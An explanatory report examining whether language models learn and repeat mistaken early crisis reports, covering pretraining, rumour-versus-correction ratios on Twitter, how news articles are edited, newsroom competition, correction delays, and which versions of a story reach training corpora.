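# Early crisis reporting in training data and what language models learn from it

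## How a model learns facts from text, and the claim to be tested

Early crisis reporting is news published while the facts of an event are still unsettled. In the hours after an earthquake, a shooting or a collapse, outlets publish casualty counts, causes and names, often from officials and witnesses who know only part of what happened. Some of this turns out to be wrong. Corrections may come days or months later, and there may be fewer of them than there were original reports. A *first-wave report* is any report published while the facts were unsettled, whether or not it proved right. A *correction* is a later text that states the settled fact, whether or not it mentions the earlier error.

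Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from very large collections of text, including news. If a collection contains more mistaken early crisis reports than corrections, a model may learn the mistakes and repeat them. This concern depends on several claims about newsrooms, web archives and the mathematics of training, and a study that confirms one of them does not confirm the others.

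### Learning by prediction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. They first collect text, filter it and remove duplicates. During *pretraining*, the model processes this text, the *pretraining corpus*, for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers prepare the resulting base model for use by training it further on selected examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check.

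During pretraining the model has one task: to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, gives the usual objective. For a single text x₁, x₂, … it comes to

loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. If the model gave the token that actually follows a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm shifts the parameters a little so as to lower the loss.

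That formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the corpus changes the parameters in the same way as a true one. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) pointed out early, in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, that a sentence's likelihood is not a reliable sign that it is correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a base model as an approximation to the distribution of its training text, and add that such text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths".

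A language model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text, because completing "The capital of France is" correctly lowers its loss. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public, and resumed pretraining with a few extra passages about fictional entities, such as a government of Mars. The probability of the correct completion jumped after each of these passages, then fell as training continued on other text. On this account, a model acquires a fact by accumulating small gains, each of which partly fades before the next. The experiment included no conflicting versions of the fictional facts, so it does not show what a model learns when two versions compete.

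Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training text for Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. Its listed sources include Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as well as the company's own web crawler, licensed datasets, some user conversations and machine-written text. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, an outside evaluation of the summary, notes that Common Crawl is the only individual dataset the summary describes. Nobody outside the company can therefore count the reports of a given disaster that went into this model. Anyone who wants such counts has to use an open corpus like OLMo's, and then argue that the result applies to other models.

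### Where the text stops

The *training cutoff* is the date at which a model's training corpus ends. In practice there is more than one such date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page of product documentation, lists a training data cutoff and a separate "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the company expects the model to know events well. Both are in June 2026 for Fable 5.1. The same page gives May 2026 as the reliable date for Opus 5, although, according to the training summary, some data collection continued into July. *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Anthropic's four latest models. The *effective cutoff* is the date of the version of a source that best matches a model's knowledge, and it may be earlier than any stated date.

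When a crisis happens in the weeks just before the training cutoff, the corpus may contain only the first reports of it, because nobody has written the corrections yet.

### Recall, lookup and model belief

A model can answer a question by *recall*, which means producing the answer from its parameters. It can also answer using *retrieval*, in which a system around the model fetches documents when the user asks and places them in the model's input.

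A correct answer from a chatbot with web search gives little information about what the model learned in training. In January 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in a raid. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) reports that Wired asked ChatGPT about the raid hours later and got the reply "That didn't happen." The version Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked the same question and got the right answer because this time the system searched the web. The underlying model had probably not changed in between.

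Text in a model's input also affects it differently from text in its training corpus. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in the instructions to an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B. When the model answered in line with a false fact, it almost always cited the instructions as the source. Developers use this difference. Simon Willison, who blogs about language models, reproduced part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. The prompt includes a notice about events after the training cutoff and tells the model that the notice is its only source for them.

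The worry about first-wave reports concerns what a model recalls. Here, *model belief* means the answer a model gives the highest probability, across phrasings, without looking anything up. If twelve is the most probable completion of "The collapse killed" and the most probable reply to both "What was the death toll?" and "How many people died?", the model belief is twelve. The term implies nothing about an inner life. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar behavioural test, taken from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: a model has a belief if it consistently gives the same answer, in the same or similar words, to direct questions.

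The condition about phrasings matters because testing a model with only one wording of a question can mislead. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) measured how often models of about 100 million parameters gave the same output for two paraphrases of one question. They did so 70 per cent of the time on one set of questions, but only 26 per cent on another. Those models are tiny by present standards, but the same caution still applies.

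Some researchers use a stricter definition than consistency. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures "belief depth" by whether a model uses a fact in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. A model can meet one of these criteria and fail another. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, the paper's model used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to critique a text containing it. Consistency is enough for the question about crisis reporting, because a model that gives a wrong death toll misinforms readers even if the belief is shallow.

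### The claim in four premises

With these terms the worry becomes an argument whose steps researchers can test separately:

1. First-wave reports outnumber corrections.
2. Pretraining corpora preserve that imbalance.
3. Models favour the version that they met more often in training.
4. Nothing else in training undoes this.

The conclusion is that models come to repeat first-wave errors because the corpus contains too much first-wave reporting. This claim fails if any of the four premises is false. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance of being true, and treats the four as independent, should give the claim about a two in three chance.

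The first premise is about journalism and its readers, so no experiment on a language model can settle it. It should also be limited to first-wave reports that were mistaken, compared with the texts that correct them, because first-wave reports that proved right do no harm.

Premise 2 could fail because developers filter their text and remove duplicates, and what remains may not have the same proportions as what the press published.

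Premise 3 has a good deal of indirect support. Weidinger and colleagues expected models to assign higher likelihood to whichever account of a historical event is prominent in the training data, right or wrong. They inferred this from a known bias toward common words and did not measure it on disputed events. Later, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall in OLMo. However, *LMEnt* (2025) reports that frequency alone does not determine which facts a model learns and forgets. Both results concern how often a fact occurs, and neither shows which of two conflicting versions a model would adopt. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resolved conflicts by the number of documents on each side, and other work in which they favored sources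 that looked trustworthy. If models favor such sources, a correction from an official inquiry might outweigh several hasty reports.

Premise 4 is a negative claim, which makes it the hardest to establish. Post-training, which follows pretraining, rewards correct answers on at least some tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes later updates through continued fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts. Fine-tuning changes the parameters, so it could change a model belief. A database that the system consults when answering a question improves the answer without changing the belief.

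If the claim does fail, models may still give wrong answers about disasters. They would be doing so for some other reason.

### Errors with other causes

Several of those other reasons produce answers that look just like a first-wave error, a statement made in good faith that was already wrong when it appeared.

An *outdated fact* was true until the world changed. ChatGPT's answer about Maduro was outdated in this sense, because he had not been captured by the model's cutoff. The old and new versions of such a fact are each true of their own dates, whereas two different death tolls for the same collapse cannot both be right. Datasets do not always separate these cases. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) labels a fact "temporal" if its entry in the public database Wikidata has more than one edit. A death toll that editors corrected twice would therefore count as temporal, even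 though the number of dead never changed, so results on temporal facts are only loosely relevant to first-wave errors. Running counts cause a similar confusion, because "four dead so far" at noon may accurately report what rescuers had found by then.

A *deliberate falsehood* differs from an honest mistake in its origin. After U.S. forces captured Maduro, forged photographs circulated that appeared to show him under armed guard at an airfield. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. The forgeries spread in the same hours as honest reports, so the two can't be told apart by timing. But unlike a newsroom that gets a toll wrong, a forger has no reason to publish a correction.

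The third lookalike, *invention*, can occur without any false document in the corpus. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. They argue that such errors would arise even from an error-free corpus, especially for arbitrary facts that the corpus barely covers: if 20 per cent of birthdays appear in it exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. An error learned from hundreds of matching reports should be the same each time, whereas a guess may vary, as it did here. One wrong answer about a crisis is therefore weak evidence for the claim until someone has checked that the corpus contained the wrong version and that the model gives it consistently.

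### An invented example

In an invented example, a bridge collapses and 1,000 documents in a pretraining corpus report the death toll. Of these, 800 give a toll of twelve. The other 200 give the settled figure of seven, and they appeared on average 200 days later.

Many of the documents are copies of wire stories, which a news agency writes once and many outlets reprint. These copies are *near-duplicates*, meaning that they differ only in small details. Three wire stories account for 600 of the documents that give the figure as twelve, and one accounts for 60 of those that give it as seven.

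| Death toll | Copies of wire stories | Written independently | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve (first-wave error) | 600, from three stories | 200 | 800 |
| Seven (correction) | 60, from one story | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The *claim frequency* of one version of a fact is the number of training documents that assert it. In this example, 800 documents give the toll as twelve and 200 give it as seven, a ratio of 4 to 1. This ratio is assumed for the example rather than taken from measurements of rumours and corrections in real events. Twelve was never correct, even on the day, and because the toll was later revised down, nobody can defend the early figure as an incomplete count.

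The example assumes the first two premises, that the mistaken reports outnumber the corrections and that the corpus holds them in that proportion. The other two remain open. Under *frequency matching*, a model gives each version a probability equal to its share of the documents, so twelve would get 80 per cent and would be the model belief. The document counts alone cannot show whether real models behave that way, or whether later training would move the answer to seven.

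## How far early reports outnumber their corrections

The 4-to-1 ratio in the bridge example was an assumption. The best measurements of real ratios come from Twitter (now X), where researchers could collect millions of public posts during a crisis and count how many repeated a false claim and how many denied it. The evidence on news articles is less direct.

### The Boston Marathon rumours

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon and killed three people. Starbird, Maddock and colleagues (2014), in *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes*, collected tweets that contained "boston", "marathon", "bomb", "blast" or "explosion" from about two and a half hours after the attack until 21 April. They gathered 10.6 million tweets, 56 per cent of them retweets, from 4.7 million accounts.

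The researchers picked three rumours that later proved false and used a keyword search to find the tweets about each. They then read every distinct tweet, coded it as misinformation, correction or other, and gave all its copies the same code.

| Rumour | Tweets spreading it | Tweets correcting it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A girl died while running the marathon | 90,668 | 2,046 | 44 to 1 |
| The attack was a "false flag" | 3,793 | 212 | 18 to 1 |
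| Sunil Tripathi was one of the bombers | 22,819 | 4,485 | 5 to 1 |

The girl rumour grew out of an accurate report. At about 6:30 that evening NBC News announced that an eight-year-old spectator had died. Some 45 minutes later a Twitter user described the victim as a girl who had been running in the race, and within minutes another user deliberately added a misleading photograph of a young runner. *Characterizing Online Rumoring Behavior Using Multi-Dimensional Signatures* (Maddock, Starbird and colleagues, 2015), a follow-up on the same data, puts the peak at 9:50 pm, with 2,266 false tweets in ten minutes. Corrections peaked less than an hour later, at 56 in ten minutes. False tweets and corrections often rose and fell together, with corrections a little behind, and the rumour kept circulating at a low level after people stopped correcting it.

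According to the false-flag story, the US government had staged the attack, using Navy SEALs or private security contractors. The story peaked on 17 April but never disappeared, and it was growing again when the collection ended, although police had caught the surviving bomber by then. Starbird and colleagues doubt that the corrections had much effect. The people who wrote them mostly criticised the speculation among themselves and did not engage with the people spreading it.

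Sunil Tripathi was a 22-year-old student who had been missing since March. On the evening of 18 April, hours after the FBI published photographs of two suspects, a few Twitter users said he looked like one of them. The idea spread at one to three tweets a minute until 2:50 the next morning, when a tweet wrongly claimed that the police radio had named him. Misinformation jumped from 40 to 4,690 tweets per ten minutes, then fell steadily. Corrections nearly matched it at 5:21 am, as users passed on a statement from NBC that Tripathi was not a suspect. They overtook it at 6:48, just after the FBI named the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, and stayed ahead from then on because people kept discussing what had gone wrong.

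The Tripathi rumour is the closest of the three to an honest first-wave error. The photograph of the girl was a deliberate fake, and the false-flag story was a conspiracy theory that no official finding was likely to end. Tripathi's overall ratio of 5 to 1 is close to the one assumed for the bridge, but the change over time is more encouraging, because a sample of tweets about him from 20 April would have contained mostly corrections.

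These ratios also use a narrow definition of a correction. To find tweets about the third rumour, the researchers searched for "Sunil" or "Tripathi". That search would have missed a tweet that only named the Tsarnaev brothers as the bombers, although such a tweet counts as a correction here because it stated the settled fact. It would also have missed most tweets reporting that the dead child was a boy. If the researchers had counted every tweet that stated the settled fact, all three ratios would have been lower, and correct tweets about the bombers' identity would very probably have outnumbered false ones. Premise 1 therefore looks weakest for the central facts of a famous event, which almost every later text repeats, and more plausible for side details that later accounts leave out.

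### Retweets and the contrast with Chile

Much of the imbalance in Boston came from retweets. Maddock and colleagues recoded the tweets into finer categories and reported how many in each were retweets. In the girl rumour, retweets made up 97.6 per cent of the misinformation but only 48.2 per cent of the corrections. Excluding retweets, and counting doubtful or questioning tweets with the side they lean towards, about 2,200 tweets spread the rumour and 1,100 challenged it. The ratio falls from 44:1 to 2:1. For the Tripathi rumour, it falls from 5:1 to just over 3:1.

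The ratio for the false-flag story hardly changes, staying above 20 to 1. But many tweets about it that were not retweets had identical wording. One headline from the website InfoWars appeared 699 times, probably because readers pressed a button on the page that wrote the tweet for them.

Corrections also used more varied language. A sample of 100 distinct misinformation tweets about the girl contained 260 different words, while a sample of 100 distinct corrections contained 414. Removing copies and near-copies would therefore remove a much larger share of the rumour tweets than of the corrections.

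A study of the Chilean earthquake of February 2010 seems to contradict the Boston result. Starbird and colleagues cite its ratio of false tweets to corrections as about 1 to 1. Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete (2013) report the underlying counts in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media*. They collected 4.7 million tweets over four days, chose seven false rumours and seven true news items, and classified between 42 and 700 tweets on each. On the false rumours, 502 tweets affirmed the claim, 836 denied it and 216 questioned it, so denials outnumbered affirmations by about 5 to 3. On the true items, only 4 of the 1,181 tweets were denials.

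The difference from Boston is smaller than it looks. Castillo and colleagues discarded identical retweets before counting, whereas the Boston ratios include them. Also, 605 of the 836 denials were about a single rumour, of a tsunami warning in Valparaíso. The other six rumours had 457 affirmations and 231 denials, a ratio of 2 to 1, which is the same as for the girl rumour in Boston without its retweets.

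The ratio of affirming to denying tweets still varies widely between rumours. After the Chilean earthquake, 218 tweets affirmed that looting had broken out in some districts of Santiago and 2 denied it. A rumour that the Villarrica volcano had become active drew 55 affirming tweets and 79 denials. The ratio may depend partly on whether anybody with authority publishes a denial that others can pass on. NBC and the FBI denied the rumour about Tripathi, while mainstream outlets never addressed the false-flag story. Ten rumours are too few to test that explanation, and their average is of little use for predicting the ratio in the next crisis.

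*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) covered a broader sample of nine news events from 2014 and 2015, including the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and the Germanwings crash. Journalists followed the events and marked which widely retweeted claims were rumours, and how each turned out. In the 330 conversations analysed, users tended to support a rumour while it was unresolved, whether or not it was true. Denials outnumbered support only for false rumours that someone had already debunked. Tweets denying a rumour also got the fewest retweets.

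Of those 330 conversations, 159 concerned rumours that proved true, 68 concerned false ones, and 103 concerned rumours that remained unresolved. About 70 per cent of the resolved conversations therefore started from a correct claim. Going by these figures, a corpus full of first-wave reports would contain more true claims than false ones, but that would not help a model with the particular facts that the early reports got wrong.

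All of these counts come from Twitter between 2010 and 2015. False claims usually outnumbered explicit denials, at ratios from 2 to 1 to more than 40 to 1, though the Boston and Chile counts both include exceptions when broken down by time or by rumour.

### How news articles change

On a newspaper website, unlike on Twitter, an editor can alter an article after publication, so a correction may replace the error instead of appearing as a second document. The edit alone does not determine which version reaches a training corpus.

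*Learning At Web-Scale*, a blog post from the GDELT Project, which monitors news worldwide by computer, describes a typical error in early reporting. During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021, a State Department official told the Senate that 4,100 Americans remained in the country. A wave of articles accurately repeated the official's figure until the department retracted it, saying the official had misspoken. GDELT sees such retractions every day, according to the post, and they "can dominate early information in fast-breaking events". The post doesn't report how many articles carried the figure or how many were later amended.

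A Tow Center report in the Columbia Journalism Review found that many news sites did little or no checking of the claims they passed on, and instead linked to other media reports, which often cited only further media reports. The sites were also inconsistent at best in following up on rumours they had covered. An outlet that publishes a false rumour and never returns to it adds a mistaken report to the record without a correction.

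The largest body of evidence on what editors change is a collection of successive versions of news articles in English and French. *NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024) classifies these changes by purpose. The researchers worked with two journalists and a copy editor to define 20 detailed categories in four groups (factual, stylistic, narrative and other). A factual change might add a quotation or update an event, a stylistic change might fix grammar or tone, and a narrative change might add background or analysis. Eleven people with editing experience labelled more than 9,200 pairs of sentences from 507 pairs of article versions. The researchers trained a model on these labels and ran it over the whole collection.

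| What happened to the sentence | Factual | Stylistic | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 358,900 | 104 | 840,329 |
| Deleted | 21,671 | 6,088 | 330,039 |
| Edited | 102,499 | 644,243 | 411,292 |

Of the 2.7 million changes, 483,070, or 18 per cent, are factual. That figure overstates how often the facts of a story changed, because about three quarters of the factual changes involved quotations. Only about 97,000 changes, or 3.6 per cent of the total, were to the events themselves. Spangher and colleagues also report the factual share by subject, which ranges from 1.6 per cent for business stories to 6.4 per cent for disaster stories. Even the highest of these shares is far below 18 per cent, so they can't be a breakdown of the counts in the table, and the paper does not explain the difference.

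The scheme has a category for corrections, defined as changes that fix a factual error in the earlier version. The model applied it 48 times in the entire collection. That count is not a reliable measure of how often newspapers correct themselves, because the model handled rare categories badly and the labelling instructions put a rising death toll under event updates. A toll that was wrong from the start may well have ended up there too, since the two kinds of change can look identical on the page. The labels still support the modest finding that most edits to published articles leave the facts unchanged, so a later version of an article is not necessarily a corrected one.

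Crisis reports seem to contain the kind of sentence that changes most. The researchers examined 100 sentences by hand and found that half of those that later received a factual update mentioned a recent event, compared with 8 per cent of the others. Statistics appeared in 28 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second. Their model rated "There are no immediate reports of casualties" among the sentences most likely to change.

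### Why competing outlets publish errors

*Competition and Errors in Breaking News* (Shahanaghi, 2022) proposes an economic model to explain why outlets publish before they know the facts, even though they lose readers' trust when they get things wrong.

Several outlets hear of a story that is either true or false, and all begin with the same estimate of the probability that it is true. Each then looks for confirmation, for instance from a contact in the police. If the story is true, confirmation reaches each outlet at a random moment, at an average rate λ. If it is false, confirmation never comes. An outlet may publish once, at any time, with or without confirmation. The *n*th outlet to publish receives

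kₙα − β if the story is false, and kₙα if it is true.

Here kₙ is the audience available to the *n*th outlet to publish, which is largest for the first. The outlet's credibility, α, is the probability readers assign to the outlet having confirmed the story, and β is the penalty for being caught in an error. If an outlet has no confirmation but thinks the story is true with probability *p*, its expected gain from publishing at once is therefore kₙα − β(1 − *p*).

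Waiting is informative. For an outlet that starts from a probability p₀ and has no rivals to watch, the probability after a time *t* without confirmation is

p = p₀e^(−λt) / (p₀e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀).

If p₀ is 0.5 and confirmations of a true story arrive on average once every two hours, two hours without one lower *p* to 0.27, which makes the waiting outlet less willing to publish.

Shahanaghi shows that errors occur in this model even without competition. Readers cannot see whether an outlet checked a particular story, so once they have formed a view of its credibility, it can profit from skipping the check if β is small. An outlet that could commit in advance to checking would always report truthfully.

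Competition makes errors more likely in two ways. Outlets hurry because the first to publish gets the largest audience, and they also learn from each other's reports. Suppose a rival's report raises an outlet's estimate that a story is true from 0.5 to 0.8. The outlet's expected penalty for error falls from 0.5β to 0.2β, and it may now publish without confirming the story itself. Shahanaghi calls this the copycat effect and suggests that it explains why errors cluster, as they did after the Boston bombing. An additional competitor makes unconfirmed reports more likely early on, but if it still hasn't published later, the others have reason to doubt the story.

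Shahanaghi illustrates this theoretical model with well-known blunders but does not fit it to data. The model gives a reason to expect many copies of one mistake within a short time, which is half of premise 1. It does not address the other half, because no outlet in it ever publishes a correction. The model also assumes that confirmation is never wrong, but in the Afghan case the figure came from the State Department itself, so a careful reporter who waited for official confirmation would have printed the same number.

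### How long corrections take

The delay before a correction matters because interest in an event fades. Suppose every report before some moment gives the wrong version and every later one gives the right version. If a share F of all coverage has appeared by that moment, the ratio of wrong to right reports is F / (1 − F). The bridge's ratio of 4 to 1 would require an F of 80 per cent.

On Twitter, F rises quickly. Starbird and colleagues cite an earlier finding that half of all retweets occur within an hour of the original tweet and 75 per cent within a day. By the formula, the ratio would be 1 to 1 for a correction after one hour and 3 to 1 for a correction after a day. The rumour about the girl moved faster, taking off at about 8:15 pm and reaching 90 per cent of its volume by 10:45 the next morning, about 14 and a half hours later. Zubiaga and colleagues found that the median true rumour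 took about two hours to resolve and the median false one more than 14. If the girl rumour had been refuted after the median time for a false rumour, about 90 per cent of its volume would already have passed. The medians leave out the slowest cases, because for 98 of the 227 conversations about true or false rumours the journalists found no tweet that settled the matter.

News coverage probably fades more slowly than retweets. Trials, inquiries and anniversaries also prompt new articles long after the event, written by people who usually know the settled facts. Twitter figures are therefore a poor guide to F for newspapers and are likely to overstate the imbalance.

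Some corrections arrive within hours, as with Tripathi, but casualty figures can take days to correct. Starbird and colleagues' total of 264 injured in the Boston bombing comes from a *Boston Globe* article published nine days after the attack, under a headline about the reduction in the toll.

Official advice on how COVID-19 spreads took far longer to change. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a graphic headed "FACT CHECK: COVID-19 is NOT airborne". The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a copy as evidence. According to the graphic, the droplets that carry the virus are too heavy to hang in the air. WHO's scientific brief *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020), published the next day, was more guarded and described droplets and contact as the primary routes.

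A group of scientists wrote to WHO to object on 1 April, according to UN News' *WHO to issue new brief on airborne transmission* (2020), and by July hundreds had signed an open letter. WHO published a new brief on 9 July. It discussed aerosols, the fine particles that stay suspended in air, but WHYY, an American public radio station, reported that WHO still thought them unlikely to be a significant source of infection. The timeline *Changing views of how COVID spreads* shows that WHO later accepted that aerosols could carry the virus beyond one metre indoors, and first used the word "airborne" for this on 23 December 2021, almost 21 months after the graphic. WHO made the change by quietly updating a page of questions and answers, according to Advisory Board's (2022) summary of an article in *Nature*.

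This was a gradual change of emphasis, and even the final wording says that the virus spreads mainly between people in close contact. Documents on such a question are harder to sort into early reports and corrections than documents on a death toll. The 21-month delay did not necessarily produce a large imbalance between the two, because people kept writing about the pandemic throughout that time, and many scientists contradicted WHO's position well before WHO changed it. WHO's website still carries the March 2020 brief, under a notice that a newer version exists.

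## Which versions of a story end up in training corpora

WHO's brief of March 2020 is still online, so a web crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) can collect it today along with the documents that replaced it. It is less certain which versions of a news report will end up in a training corpus. An editor may rewrite a page before any crawler visits, other sites may keep copies of the old text, and developers discard much of what crawlers collect. According to premise 2, the imbalance between mistaken reports and corrections remains after these steps. Some of the steps favour the early version and others the corrected one, and researchers have measured only a few of them.

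### From the news page to the corpus

Spangher, Ren and colleagues (2022) collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles for *NewsEdits*, a study of how news sites revise their stories, treating each web address as one article. The median article had two updates. At outlets known for breaking news, such as the Associated Press and the *New York Times*, the median time to an update was under two hours. A crawler that arrives after an editor replaces the text can collect only the new version, so overwriting should favour the corrected version when the editor fixes the mistake on the original page. This is an inference from how the sites work, and most updates leave the facts of a story unchanged.

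The size of this effect depends on how soon the crawler arrives. Common Crawl publishes its archive as a series of crawls, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) gives their median duration as 13.1 days. If a crawler visits an article at a random moment in the 13.1 days after publication, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding the uncorrected text when the editor corrects it after two hours, and a 53 per cent chance when the correction takes a week.

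Common Crawl also runs a news archive, CC-News, whose crawler works continuously. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) explains that the crawler finds articles through feeds and news sitemaps, which are machine-readable lists published by news sites. These lists mostly contain new articles, so the crawler probably reaches stories sooner and collects more text before anyone has corrected it. A corpus that draws on CC-News may therefore contain more first versions than one built only from the general crawls.

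A wire story appears at many web addresses at once. When the agency corrects it, every outlet that reprinted the story has to change its own copy, and some never do. Syndication therefore probably makes the early version more common in training corpora, though this too is an inference.

Developers often combine many crawls, and a page that stays online can appear in several of them. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev et al., 2026) reports that 32 per cent of the distinct web texts in 26 crawls of German academic websites appeared in at least two crawls. News sites may differ, but the principle should carry over. A version that was online for two hours is unlikely to appear in more than one crawl, while every later crawl can collect the version that replaced it. Repeated crawling therefore favours the text that stays online longest, whether that is a corrected version or a mistake that nobody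 fixed.

Removing repeated text can cancel this advantage. For *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) built a corpus from 114 monthly Common Crawl dumps and removed near-duplicates only within each month. They worried that removing them across months might delete updated pages on which only a few key facts had changed.

Filtering comes next. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, only 58 per cent of Common Crawl's 194.9 billion page captures loaded successfully and yielded at least 500 characters of clean text. A threshold like this would remove both a two-line news flash and a two-line correction. The programs that extract an article also strip out menus, advertisements and other surrounding material. They might remove a correction notice in a separate box, so a corpus could contain WHO's 2020 brief without the notice that a newer version exists. These filters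 do not check whether a text is true, and it would take a count to show which version of a story they favour overall.

Finally, some publishers have withdrawn from web crawls. Common Crawl removed *New York Times* articles from recent dumps over copyright concerns and stopped collecting them, according to *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024). The number of articles in CC-News peaked at 18.1 million in November 2022 and dropped from 2023, which Lazzaroni and colleagues suggest may be because many news publishers began to block Common Crawl's crawler that year. If a disaster happened in 2022 and the official inquiry reported in 2024, a publisher that blocked the crawler in between would have contributed its first reports but not its account of the findings, which favours the early version. For events after the block, the publisher would contribute neither. Developers with a licence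 may still have the text from another source.

### What *Dated Data* measured

The closest measurement of which versions reach a corpus, and how they affect a model, concerns Wikipedia rather than news. Cheng and colleagues downloaded monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They tested which month's text each of several language models predicted best.

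Their measure is perplexity, which is the average loss per token, converted to a more intuitive scale. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(loss / N),

where the loss is the same sum that pretraining lowers.

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one that gives every token 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. Two versions of a Wikipedia page share most of their wording, so if a model has lower perplexity on the 2019 version than on the 2022 version, it was probably trained on text closer to the 2019 version.

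Cheng and colleagues measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the results and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Nearby months often have averages almost as low, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

They then checked these results against the training data, searching nearly 4 trillion tokens from open corpora:

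1. For each page, they used the opening 512 words as a query and retrieved the ten best matches.
2. They compared each match with every monthly version of the page, counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other.
3. If the closest version differed by less than 20 per cent of the match's length, they counted the match as a copy of that month's version.

Perplexity tended to be lowest for the months with the most copies. Three models trained on a corpus called the Pile were the clearest case. The Pile's makers deliberately counted its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and all three models fitted March 2020 best.

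RedPajama, a set of open models meant to reproduce Meta's LLaMA, gave a different result. Its corpus includes a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 and five Common Crawl dumps from 2019 to 2023. Yet over 80 per cent of the matched Wikipedia documents in the corpus were versions from before 2023, and RedPajama fitted text from mid-2019 best. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New Common Crawl dumps contain a lot of old text, and a 2023 dump includes Wikipedia versions from as far back as 2016. Deduplication also missed many copies.

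RefinedWeb, a corpus used to train the Falcon models, excludes every page on wikipedia.org. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles in it, because other websites had copied them, and a model trained only on this corpus best fitted Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020. Uncorrected copies of a news story presumably remain on other sites in the same way after the agency that published it makes a correction.

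### Old versions and false reports

This is good evidence that corpora hold several versions of the same document and that old versions can outnumber new ones. But an old version is not necessarily wrong. A 2019 article may differ from its 2023 version because the world changed, or because editors added material or tidied the prose. Cheng and colleagues did not sort the differences by type, and they chose pages for their number of edits, not for any connection to a crisis.

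A surplus of old versions can even favour the correction, if most of them date from after it was made. Suppose the invented bridge collapsed in April 2016 and its Wikipedia page gave the death toll as twelve for 200 days before an editor changed it to seven. The wrong figure would appear in about 7 of the 85 monthly versions up to April 2023. In a corpus dominated by text from 2019, nearly all copies of the page would have the right toll. If the bridge had collapsed in the spring of 2019 instead, most copies in the same corpus would have the wrong one.

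An average over 512 tokens is also a poor measure of what a model learned about any single fact. A death toll takes up one or two of those tokens, so a model could fit the 2019 version of a page best and still give the corrected figure.

Cheng and colleagues ran a second test on news, using 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. The models trained on the Pile predicted articles from early 2020 onwards less well, which matches the end of the Pile's web data, so here the effective cutoff agreed with the stated one. But each article appeared in the test only once, so the result shows when the models' news coverage stopped, not which version of a story they were trained on.

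### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Companies that sell access to their models rarely let outsiders measure perplexity on a text of their choice, so in most later studies researchers ask the models about facts with known dates and look for the date after which the answers get worse.

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and an algorithm to find the dates at which a model's scores drop. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 2,226 facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice finance questions for each month since January 2023 to find the month in which accuracy settles at a lower level.

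| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Measured cutoff | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | October 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | Mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
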